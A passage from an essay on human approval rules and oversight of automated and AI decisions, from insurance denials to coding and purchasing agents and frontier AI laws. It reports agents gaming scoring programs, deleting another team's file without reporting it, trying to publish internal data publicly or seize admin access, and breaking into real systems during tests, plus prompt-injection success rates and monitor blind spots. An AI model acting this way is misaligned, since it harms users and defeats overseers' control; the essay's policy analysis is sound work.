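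AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. A benefits agency therefore can't avoid the requirements by having a clerk confirm each refusal, as a European company might try to do with Article 22. This removes one motive for nominal approval. It also avoids disputes over the word "solely", although lawyers can still argue about whether an output was a "principal" basis for a decision.

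The memorandum's weakness is enforcement. Each agency largely decides which oversight is suitable, and its chief AI officer can waive requirements that would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. Agencies had a year to comply and are supposed to stop using high-impact systems that don't meet the requirements. But the memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, so a person whose benefits an agency wrongly stops would normally have to sue under another law.

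### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

American health insurance has had approval rules for much longer. Insurers may refuse to pay for treatment that is not medically necessary, and many states require a doctor to make that judgment. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

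Cigna's PxDx software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for it. According to former employees, doctors then signed denials for the mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. The doctors spent a total of 100 hours on 300,000 denials over two months. At five minutes per denial, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for those two months.

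Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and that it sped up payment for routine, mostly inexpensive procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the review took place after treatment. Patients could also appeal. These points make the practice less alarming than a system that blocks an operation, but a patient could still receive an unexpected bill for several hundred dollars. In a company document that ProPublica found, Cigna estimated that only about 5% of people would appeal one type of denial, so review on request would have missed most mistakes.

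The company's defence raises doubts about the purpose of the doctor's signature. If a mismatch between two codes is enough to settle a claim, software can apply that rule and a doctor adds nothing. The signature made sense only if the claim required medical judgment, but the doctor would then need to know something about the patient, and 1.2 seconds is too short for that.

Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed. The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge thought that using an algorithm to decide would conflict with that wording if the patients' allegations were true. The ruling showed that a contract's promise of human judgment can be enforceable even if a doctor's name appears on each denial, though it did not establish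 how the doctors had worked.

### California's SB 1120

California passed Senate Bill 1120 in response to the wider use of algorithms in insurance. The law, which took effect in January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary.

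The requirement that a licensed professional make such denials would by itself have changed little at a company like Cigna, where doctors already signed them. California had also required this for years. The newer law adds that the professional must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and her individual circumstances. The software must also use information about the individual patient, not only data about groups. State regulators can inspect the software.

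The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer would not escape it by arguing that its program was simple. It also applies to reviews after treatment. But it does not cover every patient, because federal law largely exempts self-funded employer health plans from state insurance rules.

Insurers can let software approve claims, because the law requires a person to decide only when the outcome is unfavourable. Doctors spend their time on the cases in which a mistake would hurt a patient, and nobody waits for a signature on a routine payment. The insurer bears the cost of wrong approvals, so it has a financial reason to look for them itself. Limiting an approval rule to unfavourable decisions is useful when one outcome is clearly worse for the person affected. It would work less well for bail or child protection, where a wrong decision in either direction can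 do serious harm.

### From a vague word to a set of tests

The British draft guidance sets a test similar to those in the European biometric rule and the Californian law, although it is based on the word "meaningful" and they are based on a requirement that particular people approve.

| Test | ICO draft on "meaningful" involvement | AI Act, Article 14(5) | California, SB 1120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
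| Authority | Reviewer can change the decision | Reviewers have the necessary authority | The professional makes the determination |
| Competence | Training in the system's logic and limits | Competence and training | Licence, and competence in the clinical issue |
| Information | Data and factors behind the decision | Not specified | Recommendation, medical history and individual circumstances |
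| Timing | Before the decision is applied | Before anyone acts on the match | Before a denial, delay or change |
| Minimum time | None | None | None |

No drafter set a minimum review time, which is probably sensible because a dermatologist may need ten seconds for one claim and an hour for another. Experiments also give little reason to think that forced waiting makes people more careful. Review time is more useful as evidence, because an inspector can, even without knowing how long a proper review takes, conclude that nobody read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds.

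In 2019 the ICO advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the advice more carefully: decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and also cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition protects conscientious reviewers who routinely agree because the system is accurate. The advice also said that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. That confidence is part of having authority. A claims doctor, for example, may be formally free to reject the software's suggestion but fear being penalised for it because her manager ranks doctors by speed.

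An approval rule needs these tests as soon as someone disputes an approval. SB 1120 requires a professional to decide every denial for lack of medical necessity, so an insurer can't argue that its software was accurate enough to work alone. A standard such as OMB's leaves that argument open. But even after a doctor signs a denial, an inspector under SB 1120 has to ask who reviewed the case, what they looked at, and what power they had to change the result, as a Dutch judge did about the team in Kraków.

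The tests mostly cover the reviewer's position and little of her performance. The programmers who missed most of an AI agent's silent defects had the authority to change its code, the skill to read it and all the information they needed, so they would have met most of the British criteria. To find out whether review protects anyone, a regulator would also have to measure how many of the machine's mistakes reviewers catch, and none of these laws sets a figure for that.

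## Data from AI agents in use

The makers of AI agents have begun to measure what reviewers catch, partly because some of their products have used an approval rule. The best documented of these products is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the tool previously asked users by default before it wrote to any file or ran any command. No law required this, and users could turn it off, but their answers show what people do when an agent keeps asking for approval during real work.

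### How users answer permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier figure of 93%. The rise could mean that the agent improved, that users became less careful, or only that Anthropic counted different users.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual prompts. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so a user can compare it with what she wanted. A single command may mean little to her out of context. Rejecting a plan also takes little effort and may only mean that she wants something changed, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users prevented harm.

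The 97% covers only the prompts that people saw. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had created standing permissions, many of them broad enough to cover almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. A legal approval rule would forbid both practices, but the prompts would be just as tiresome. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic also found that people use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, so a developer may face hundreds of prompts in that time.

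### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* draws on millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work before it returns control to the user.

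These findings are consistent if experienced users have moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop"). Someone who can refuse a command at the approval prompt seldom needs to interrupt the agent.

The study does not show how many mistakes either group missed. It also compares people at different levels of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic similarly cautions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reprinted by The Greek Courier) that some of the change may just be users adjusting the product to suit them, because manual approval was the default.

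Most of this supervision covers short bursts of work. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, the median turn lasted 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Lawmakers writing rules for agents that work all night can therefore learn little from the typical user. Interruption is also a weaker safeguard on long jobs, because the user may be asleep or away when the agent makes a mistake.

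### What 1,053 testers missed

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the prompts with "auto mode", in which software reviews each action. It lets safe actions proceed and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

To compare human and software judgment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. The results can also be used to count the cases in which the tester and the software disagreed.

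| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the software caught 89.0%. A rule requiring both checks would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the software missed.

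The testers also refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, for which laboratory evidence was thin before this study. The new evidence isn't conclusive. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

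The result also calls for caution because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the software blocked in the study, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At the payroll company Gusto, a customer, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it says business customers who use auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is so wide that only a badly skewed test could have reversed the order.

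Anthropic's data from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow that advice use manual approval for riskier work, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

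### Inattention or justified trust

A careful user would also approve nearly all of Claude Code's prompts, because most concern routine commands such as running a test. Users sometimes reject plans, which suggests that they read what the agent shows them when it seems worth reading. People who have used the agent for hundreds of sessions have the most reason to trust it, yet they interrupt it most.

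Justified trust explains the experiment's results less well. A user with good reasons to trust an agent can still refuse a clearly dangerous command if she reads it. Early in a session, the testers refused such commands far more often than the 3% rate at which ordinary users refuse ordinary prompts, so some testers were evidently reading them. Late in a session, the testers refused 5%. The two figures come from different groups, but they suggest that by then the testers scrutinized dangerous commands hardly more than harmless ones.

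Both readings are probably right, because trust produces the inattention. If an agent is nearly always right, reading every command takes a user more effort than it saves on most days, so it is sensible to stop. She can reasonably make that choice when she is risking only her own afternoon's work, but it is worse for other people when the command could expose her customers' records.

A rule requiring approval of individual commands works poorly under either interpretation, since the prompts waste the time of users who are right to trust the agent and give little protection to those who have stopped reading them. Requiring approval of plans looks more promising, but a plan doesn't cover what an agent does when something goes wrong halfway. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another,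 someone asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The software blocked both actions, which a person who had approved the plan would have had no reason to expect.

A law that required human approval would let companies add software checks but not use them in place of that approval. Under a judgment standard, a company could use whichever check caught more problems, but it could also justify its choice with its own figures.

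### Figures from OpenAI, Google and GitHub

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers often run several agent sessions at once. The researchers still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. A researcher with four sessions open can't watch all of them, so she controls the work mostly through the tasks she sets and the results she accepts. In a November sequel, OpenAI measured agent use, researchers' time, lines of code changed and experiments. These figures show how much agents do but don't measure how well anyone checks their work.

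OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has its own automatic reviewer. Anthropic commissioned a test in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against an OpenAI model with that reviewer on, and never against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any such check, so the reviewer does not fully explain the difference. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, which may change the result. But a law that accepted "an automated check" in place of a person would need a way to judge whether the check was good enough.

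Academic researchers can study public records of agents' work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how people review and accept the security-related changes that agents propose on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Reviewers there judge a whole proposed change, which is closer to approving a plan than approving a command. Public records leave out companies' private code, where a careless approval may do more damage.

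Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research and development but that humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, which is a measure of human involvement rather than an approval rate.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a search function, corrects it twice and accepts the result without reading it. Her colleague receives a change that an agent wrote alone, reads every line and approves it. Her change counts toward the 88% that engineers steered and his does not, although he reviewed his more carefully. Google can require approval for all its code whatever the steering figure is, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that engineers must approve the AI-generated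 code. The 88% reflects how much help agents still need, so it should fall as they improve, even if Google never relaxes its approval policy.

### Consent in consumer agents

Consumer agents raise the same problem with purchases, messages and deletions. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). They can also act without a new request. A user who connects her email and a shopping account has therefore given broad consent in advance, much like an officer who sets a drone's search area. How much control she keeps depends on whether the agent asks her again before spending her money.

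OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described that kind of second consent for an earlier product. The agent was to ask permission before actions with real consequences, such as purchases, and to require the user to watch some sensitive tasks, such as sending email. This works when the user is at her computer, but if an agent finds a cheap flight at three in the morning, she could lose the fare before she approves it.

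In October 2026 Anthropic moved further away from asking users for approval when it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual paid plans and its team plan. In auto mode, safe actions go ahead, while the software blocks risky ones and Claude looks for another approach. Anthropic plans to notify administrators on the enterprise plan before their default changes. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. Anthropic made that choice for most of its paying users, who can reverse it in their settings if they know the option exists.

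Consent prompts are also more useful for some kinds of action than others. A purchase prompt can show the item, the seller and the price, which is nearly everything that matters. To approve a message, the user has to read it and think about how the recipient will take it. A deletion prompt can name the file but may not show who else needs it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report.

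Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and 1,566 as overeagerness, and some complaints received both labels. Only 121 involved severe harm. The complaints are unverified and come from people who were annoyed enough to post them, and the number of sessions without problems is unknown. But they suggest that a rule limited to deletions would leave out many actions that users object to.

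### How widely cheating rates vary

The deletion test comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios.

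The table applies some of these rates to a reviewer who checks 1,000 finished tasks. The rates for Claude and Grok are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows what share of the cheating she would have to catch with each model to miss no more than four cases, which is how many she would miss with the model that cheats least if she caught half.

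| Model | Cheating rate | Cases per 1,000 tasks | Missed if she catches half | Catch rate needed to miss only four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 41 | About 20 | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 80 | 40 | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 186 | 93 | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | 509 | About 255 | 99.2% |
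| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 628 | 314 | 99.4% |

No plausible reviewer catches 99% of problems, so more review is the wrong remedy for the models at the bottom. A company should give them harmless work or choose another model. The difficulty with GPT-6.2 Astra is boredom, because its reviewer would see one case of cheating in every 125 tasks, and laboratory experiments suggest that people overlook problems that rare. A law that set the same review for every agent would require too much for some models and far too little for others.

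Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so the rates in an ordinary office could be quite different, and the ranking is more useful than the rates themselves. Measurement is also imperfect. The British government's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances.

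A lawmaker could still tie the amount of review to a measured rate. This fixed rule would adjust to each model, and an inspector could check it. The lawmaker would need to update the figures with every release, since the rates for Google's models alone include 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8%. She would also have to keep the test questions secret, as Gray Swan does, so that developers can't train their models to pass.

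### When the testers misjudged the setting

In the summer of 2026, some people in charge of AI agents did not know where the agents were working, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

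Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that OpenAI had similar trouble. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, counts at least three AI developers whose models behaved this way, and argues that at every step a person could switch off the safeguard. In Anthropic's four cases, the weakness was more ordinary because the testers wrongly believed a barrier was in place.

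A rule requiring approval of each action would probably not have helped. The approver would have seen an attack on a company she believed to be fictional, which was the purpose of the test, and she would have approved it. She would have been as badly informed as whoever approved the strike on the school at Minab. A judgment standard can also cover how people set up a test. But the testers thought their set-up was safe, so they would presumably have judged their own oversight appropriate.

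A narrower rule about the set-up would have had a better chance of working. It could forbid any test of dangerous skills until someone outside the team had tested that the environment was sealed off, and require a new check after every change. This is an approval rule applied once per test, much like the Pentagon's senior review of a weapon before fielding. Unlike a rule requiring a signature on each action, it would have required someone to check whether the environment was sealed off, which everyone was wrong about.

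The law could also require developers to build agents that stop and ask when the evidence contradicts what people have told them about their surroundings. The American directive requires something similar of a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its intended limits. This duty would address a real fault, because Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. However, it would work only as well as the model's training. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so a person following the tests live, with an accurate list of the systems included in them, could probably have noticed the problem and stopped the tests.

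## Rules written or proposed for frontier and agentic AI

Developers of frontier AI mostly decide for themselves how much human control to keep over their models. Laws passed since 2025 require them to publish a plan but leave most of its content open. Guidance on AI agents is more specific but voluntary. Singapore's guidance, for example, names actions that a person should approve. The clearest binding approval rule that now affects agents is in European payment law, and legislators wrote it years before AI agents could make purchases.

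### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to companies that develop such models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and comply with a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including how it reviews a model's risks when deciding on release. The law doesn't specify who must approve the release. A company could apparently comply by publishing and following a framework that left the decision to one product manager.

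The statute uses the words "no meaningful human oversight" only in its definition of a catastrophic risk. One such risk is that a model carries out a cyberattack or a theft without such oversight and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition identifies the disasters a developer has to plan for but doesn't require anyone to supervise the model.

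SB 53 is more open to outside checks than the Pentagon's standard, because anyone can compare a developer's actions with its published framework. But a developer can change a limit it finds inconvenient, and then has 30 days to publish the revised framework and a justification.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 bring it closer to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. This makes the duty clearer but doesn't settle how much human control is enough. A new office in the state's financial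 regulator can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York could add fixed requirements without a new statute.

California sets fixed deadlines for reporting accidents. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and the 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests would probably not have met it, since nobody has reported injuries or damage on the required scale and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

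### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models that are separate from the oversight duty for high-risk systems in Article 14. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art practices". A developer that signs the code promises to go ahead with a model only if the model's systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable".

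The developer makes that determination using criteria it wrote. It must define measurable risk levels, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin. It must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office therefore sees the reasoning, whereas outsiders never see the reasoning behind the Pentagon's senior review. But the code doesn't require human approval for any action by the model.

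The code often uses the word "appropriate" and, unlike the American directive, defines it. The glossary, reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. That would rule out a precaution that plainly doesn't work, but it wouldn't settle an argument between a developer that thinks three weeks of testing is enough and an official who wants eight.

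The code is firmer about who does what inside the company. A developer can meet its duty to allocate responsibility by, among other things, giving the job of monitoring risk to an executive who doesn't also run research or products. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines: two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The break-ins by AI models would be more likely to require a report under the code than in California, because a cyberattack can qualify even if it hurts no one.

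### Guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, which Conventus Law calls the first in the world designed specifically for them. In the current edition, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA advises companies to set checkpoints that require human approval. It suggests them for irreversible actions ("permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments"), edits to sensitive data, final decisions in medicine or law, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as usual. Users can add their own limits, for instance on purchases above a certain amount.

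These are worked examples of the kind that Diver's analysis supports and the Pentagon has never published. They leave room for judgment, since a company that sends thousands of routine emails a day is unlikely to want a person to approve each one. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale".

IMDA also tells companies to check the approvers, and suggests tracking how fast they respond and how often they reject or change an action. A low rate of rejections and changes can be a sign, though not proof, that approval is only nominal. If the system cannot reach a supervisor, IMDA suggests that it refuse the action by default.

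One company in the framework, Terminal 3, has an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that limits which records the agent can use and how much it can transfer in total. Software enforces the payment limit. Tencent's coding agent needs approval more often. It can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. Approval of a command can be permanent, but the agent must ask again if a later version of the command looks suspicious.

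China's cyberspace regulator and two other government bodies issued guidelines on agents on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidelines divide decisions into those only users may make, those that need a user's authorisation, and those an agent may make by itself. This is a promising structure for an approval rule, but the guidelines don't specify which decisions belong in each category. They also give users "ultimate decision-making authority" over what agents do autonomously. In practice, this probably means that users can set limits and stop the agent, since approving each action beforehand would leave it no autonomy.

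China is preparing more detailed rules. MLex (2026) reported in July that standard setters had published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, and that a mandatory national standard was in development. In August a state-backed payment association issued guidelines with a "know your agent" mechanism, according to Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026). The name echoes banks' "know your customer" checks. Knowing which agent made a payment helps an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't establish that the agent's owner wanted the purchase.

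The United States is at an earlier stage. According to the law firm Pillsbury, in spring 2026 its standards institute, NIST, was still collecting views on agents from banks, hospitals and schools, and had published a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and authority. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in March that it would consider whether payments by agents need new regulation (Payment Expert, 2026).

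### Payment authentication

European and British law generally requires banks and other payment providers to check that the person paying online is really their customer. This check, called strong customer authentication, uses at least two different methods, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. According to the law firm Linklaters, the British version applies when people make electronic payments or access their payment accounts online. For an online payment, the code must also be tied to the amount and the recipient, so a thief can't reuse it to send more money to someone else.

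This works as an approval rule, and it seems to have done some good. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) cites a review that found the technical standards behind it had reduced fraud but also burdened customers. The approver's question is unusually easy here because she is the customer, so she knows whether she is trying to buy a €60 pair of shoes and is spending her own money.

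AI agents make the question harder. A customer who tells an agent to find a birthday present for her father may not recognise the shop or know what the present should cost. If she gives the agent her password and access to her phone's messages, it could pass the authentication check without her. Every payment would then be authenticated even though no person had approved it.

European payment law already tries to spare customers constant approvals. Under the European Commission's technical standards of 2018, a provider can skip the customer approval check for online payments of up to €30, until the customer has made five in a row or spent €100, depending on which count the provider uses. It can also skip the check for some larger card payments that look low-risk, up to €100 if its measured fraud rate is at most 0.13% and up to €500 if the rate is at most 0.01%. This second exemption is a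 working precedent for tying the amount of human approval to a measured error rate.

The EU is keeping the duty in its new payment law. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says that providers must also offer spending limits and refuse a payment if the recipient's name doesn't match the account identifier. Both safeguards work even if nobody is watching at the time, so they should be useful against an agent's mistakes. The law firm Arthur Cox says the final text clarifies the treatment of payments started by a merchant, such as subscription charges, but an agent working for the buyer doesn't fit neatly into that category.

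Member states' ambassadors approved the package in April, according to Agence Europe (2026). Sartor and Orban, in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect that companies will have to comply in the first half of 2028.

Britain is moving from a rule towards a standard. The Treasury has committed to revoking the authentication regulations so that the FCA can write "more outcomes-based rules". Its consultation, which closed in October, also asked about authentication and liability for payments by AI agents, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on how people consent to what agents buy.

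| Instrument | Who sets the degree of human control? | Actions that need a person's approval | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | The developer, in a published framework | None | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, though a regulator can add rules | None in the duties described here | From January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | The developer, which must justify itself to the AI Office | None | On those that sign |
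| Singapore's agent framework | The company using the agent | Examples include deletions, messages and payments | No |
| China's agent guidelines | Regulators in sensitive sectors, mostly companies elsewhere | A category for them, but no list | They direct later rules |
| EU payment law | The legislator | Many online payments | Yes |

### Proposals for fixed lines

Some scientists want governments to set firmer limits on frontier AI. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a list of "red lines". The first was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The others covered seeking undue power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and deceiving designers or regulators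 about any of these actions.

Only the line on copying and improvement is an approval rule. The others have no exception for approved cases, so a model may not help design a nerve agent even if a person approves. Bengio later chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU's code, which leaves far more to developers.

The Beijing wording would need revision before it could become law. IMDA describes a common arrangement in which one agent calls on other agents to do parts of a job. If they all run on the same model, a strict reader could say the model has copied itself, and a company would repeatedly need approval for something harmless. A drafter could instead require approval before a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, leave the developer's computers.

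"Improve itself" is harder still. Agents already write much of the code at leading AI companies, and some of that code presumably helps to train the next model. Google's engineers have to approve AI-written code, so if the rule applied to each change, an engineer could satisfy it by accepting changes without reading them. An approval given before each large training run would be easier to check. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations shows that legislators can define such a run, although a developer might improve a model considerably with many smaller runs.

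In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers gave possible examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that nobody can shut down, but left the choice to governments. As of December 2026, nuclear launch is the issue on which governments have come closest to a fixed line.

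### Why a standard may work better

If a legislature had passed a law on coding agents in early 2025, it would probably have required a person to approve each command, because careful products worked that way. By August 2026, Anthropic's software was catching far more dangerous commands than people did in the company's test. The law would have kept the weaker check in place until the legislature amended it, which can take years. The European Commission proposed the new EU payment rules in June 2023, and companies will probably have until 2028 to comply.

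A standard lets a company change its method as soon as it has a better one. Under the EU code, for example, a developer that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently can have its method recognised as advancing the state of the art.

Agents also do very different jobs. Permission to edit a file matters far more on a hospital's live system than in a prototype, which is why Tencent lets users choose stricter settings for riskier projects. Some agents also take so many actions that reviewing them all would fill a person's working day, as in the earlier cost example. A legislator could exempt routine actions but would then have to define "routine" for every trade.

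This is a strong case against requiring approval for every action, but a weaker one against requiring it for a short list of rare and serious actions, which would produce few requests. It also assumes that companies will use their freedom to look for better checks, when a flexible standard also lets them look for cheaper ones.

### Why a rule may work better

Under current law, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release usually work for the company that wants to release it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the leading developers' safety policies and found that Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of its scaling policy make the company's go/no-go decision. Both may be conscientious, but the chief executive also has to think about revenue, staff and competitors' release dates.

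Competition can weaken a vague duty without anyone breaking it. Suppose one developer tests its models for eight weeks and a rival decides that three are appropriate. The first developer loses customers for five weeks with each release, and its managers start to wonder whether they could appropriately cut testing to five weeks. The standard in the EU code could then fall too, because the code defines "best practice" as whatever methods developers accept as the best at the time. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 explicitly lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the company promises to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the competitor.

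A fixed rule takes that choice away from both companies, at least where the same law binds them. A developer in another country could still release early.

A breach of a fixed rule is also easier to see than a breach of a flexible standard. An employee can report that a training run started without the required signatures, but if she thinks the testing wasn't "appropriate", she first has to win a technical argument with her managers. People can sign without reviewing anything, as at Cigna, but a court can establish that a signature is missing, and a developer would find that hard to justify after an accident.

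SB 53 gets part of this benefit by making developers keep promises they wrote themselves. An outsider can see when a company breaks a precise promise, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

### Three drafts for a purchasing agent

A manufacturer has an AI agent that orders supplies, pays for them and keeps the purchasing software running. A legislator could regulate it with any of these duties:

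1. As a standard: "The company must keep an appropriate degree of human judgment over the agent's actions."
2. As a rule: "An employee must approve each purchase before the agent makes it."
3. As a mixture: "An employee must approve any payment that takes spending with one supplier above €10,000 in 30 days, any change to a supplier's bank details, and any permanent deletion of data. For everything else, the company must keep appropriate human oversight, record what it chose and why, and show the record to an inspector on request."

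The mixture needs a monetary limit because a small payment can be as irreversible as a large one. Without the €10,000 limit, the mixture would be the same as the second draft.

The easiest case is an order for €180 of packing tape from the usual supplier. The agent can buy it under the standard and the mixture, but the rule requires an employee to approve it. If the company places 400 such orders a month and each approval takes two minutes, the employee spends more than 13 hours a month on them.

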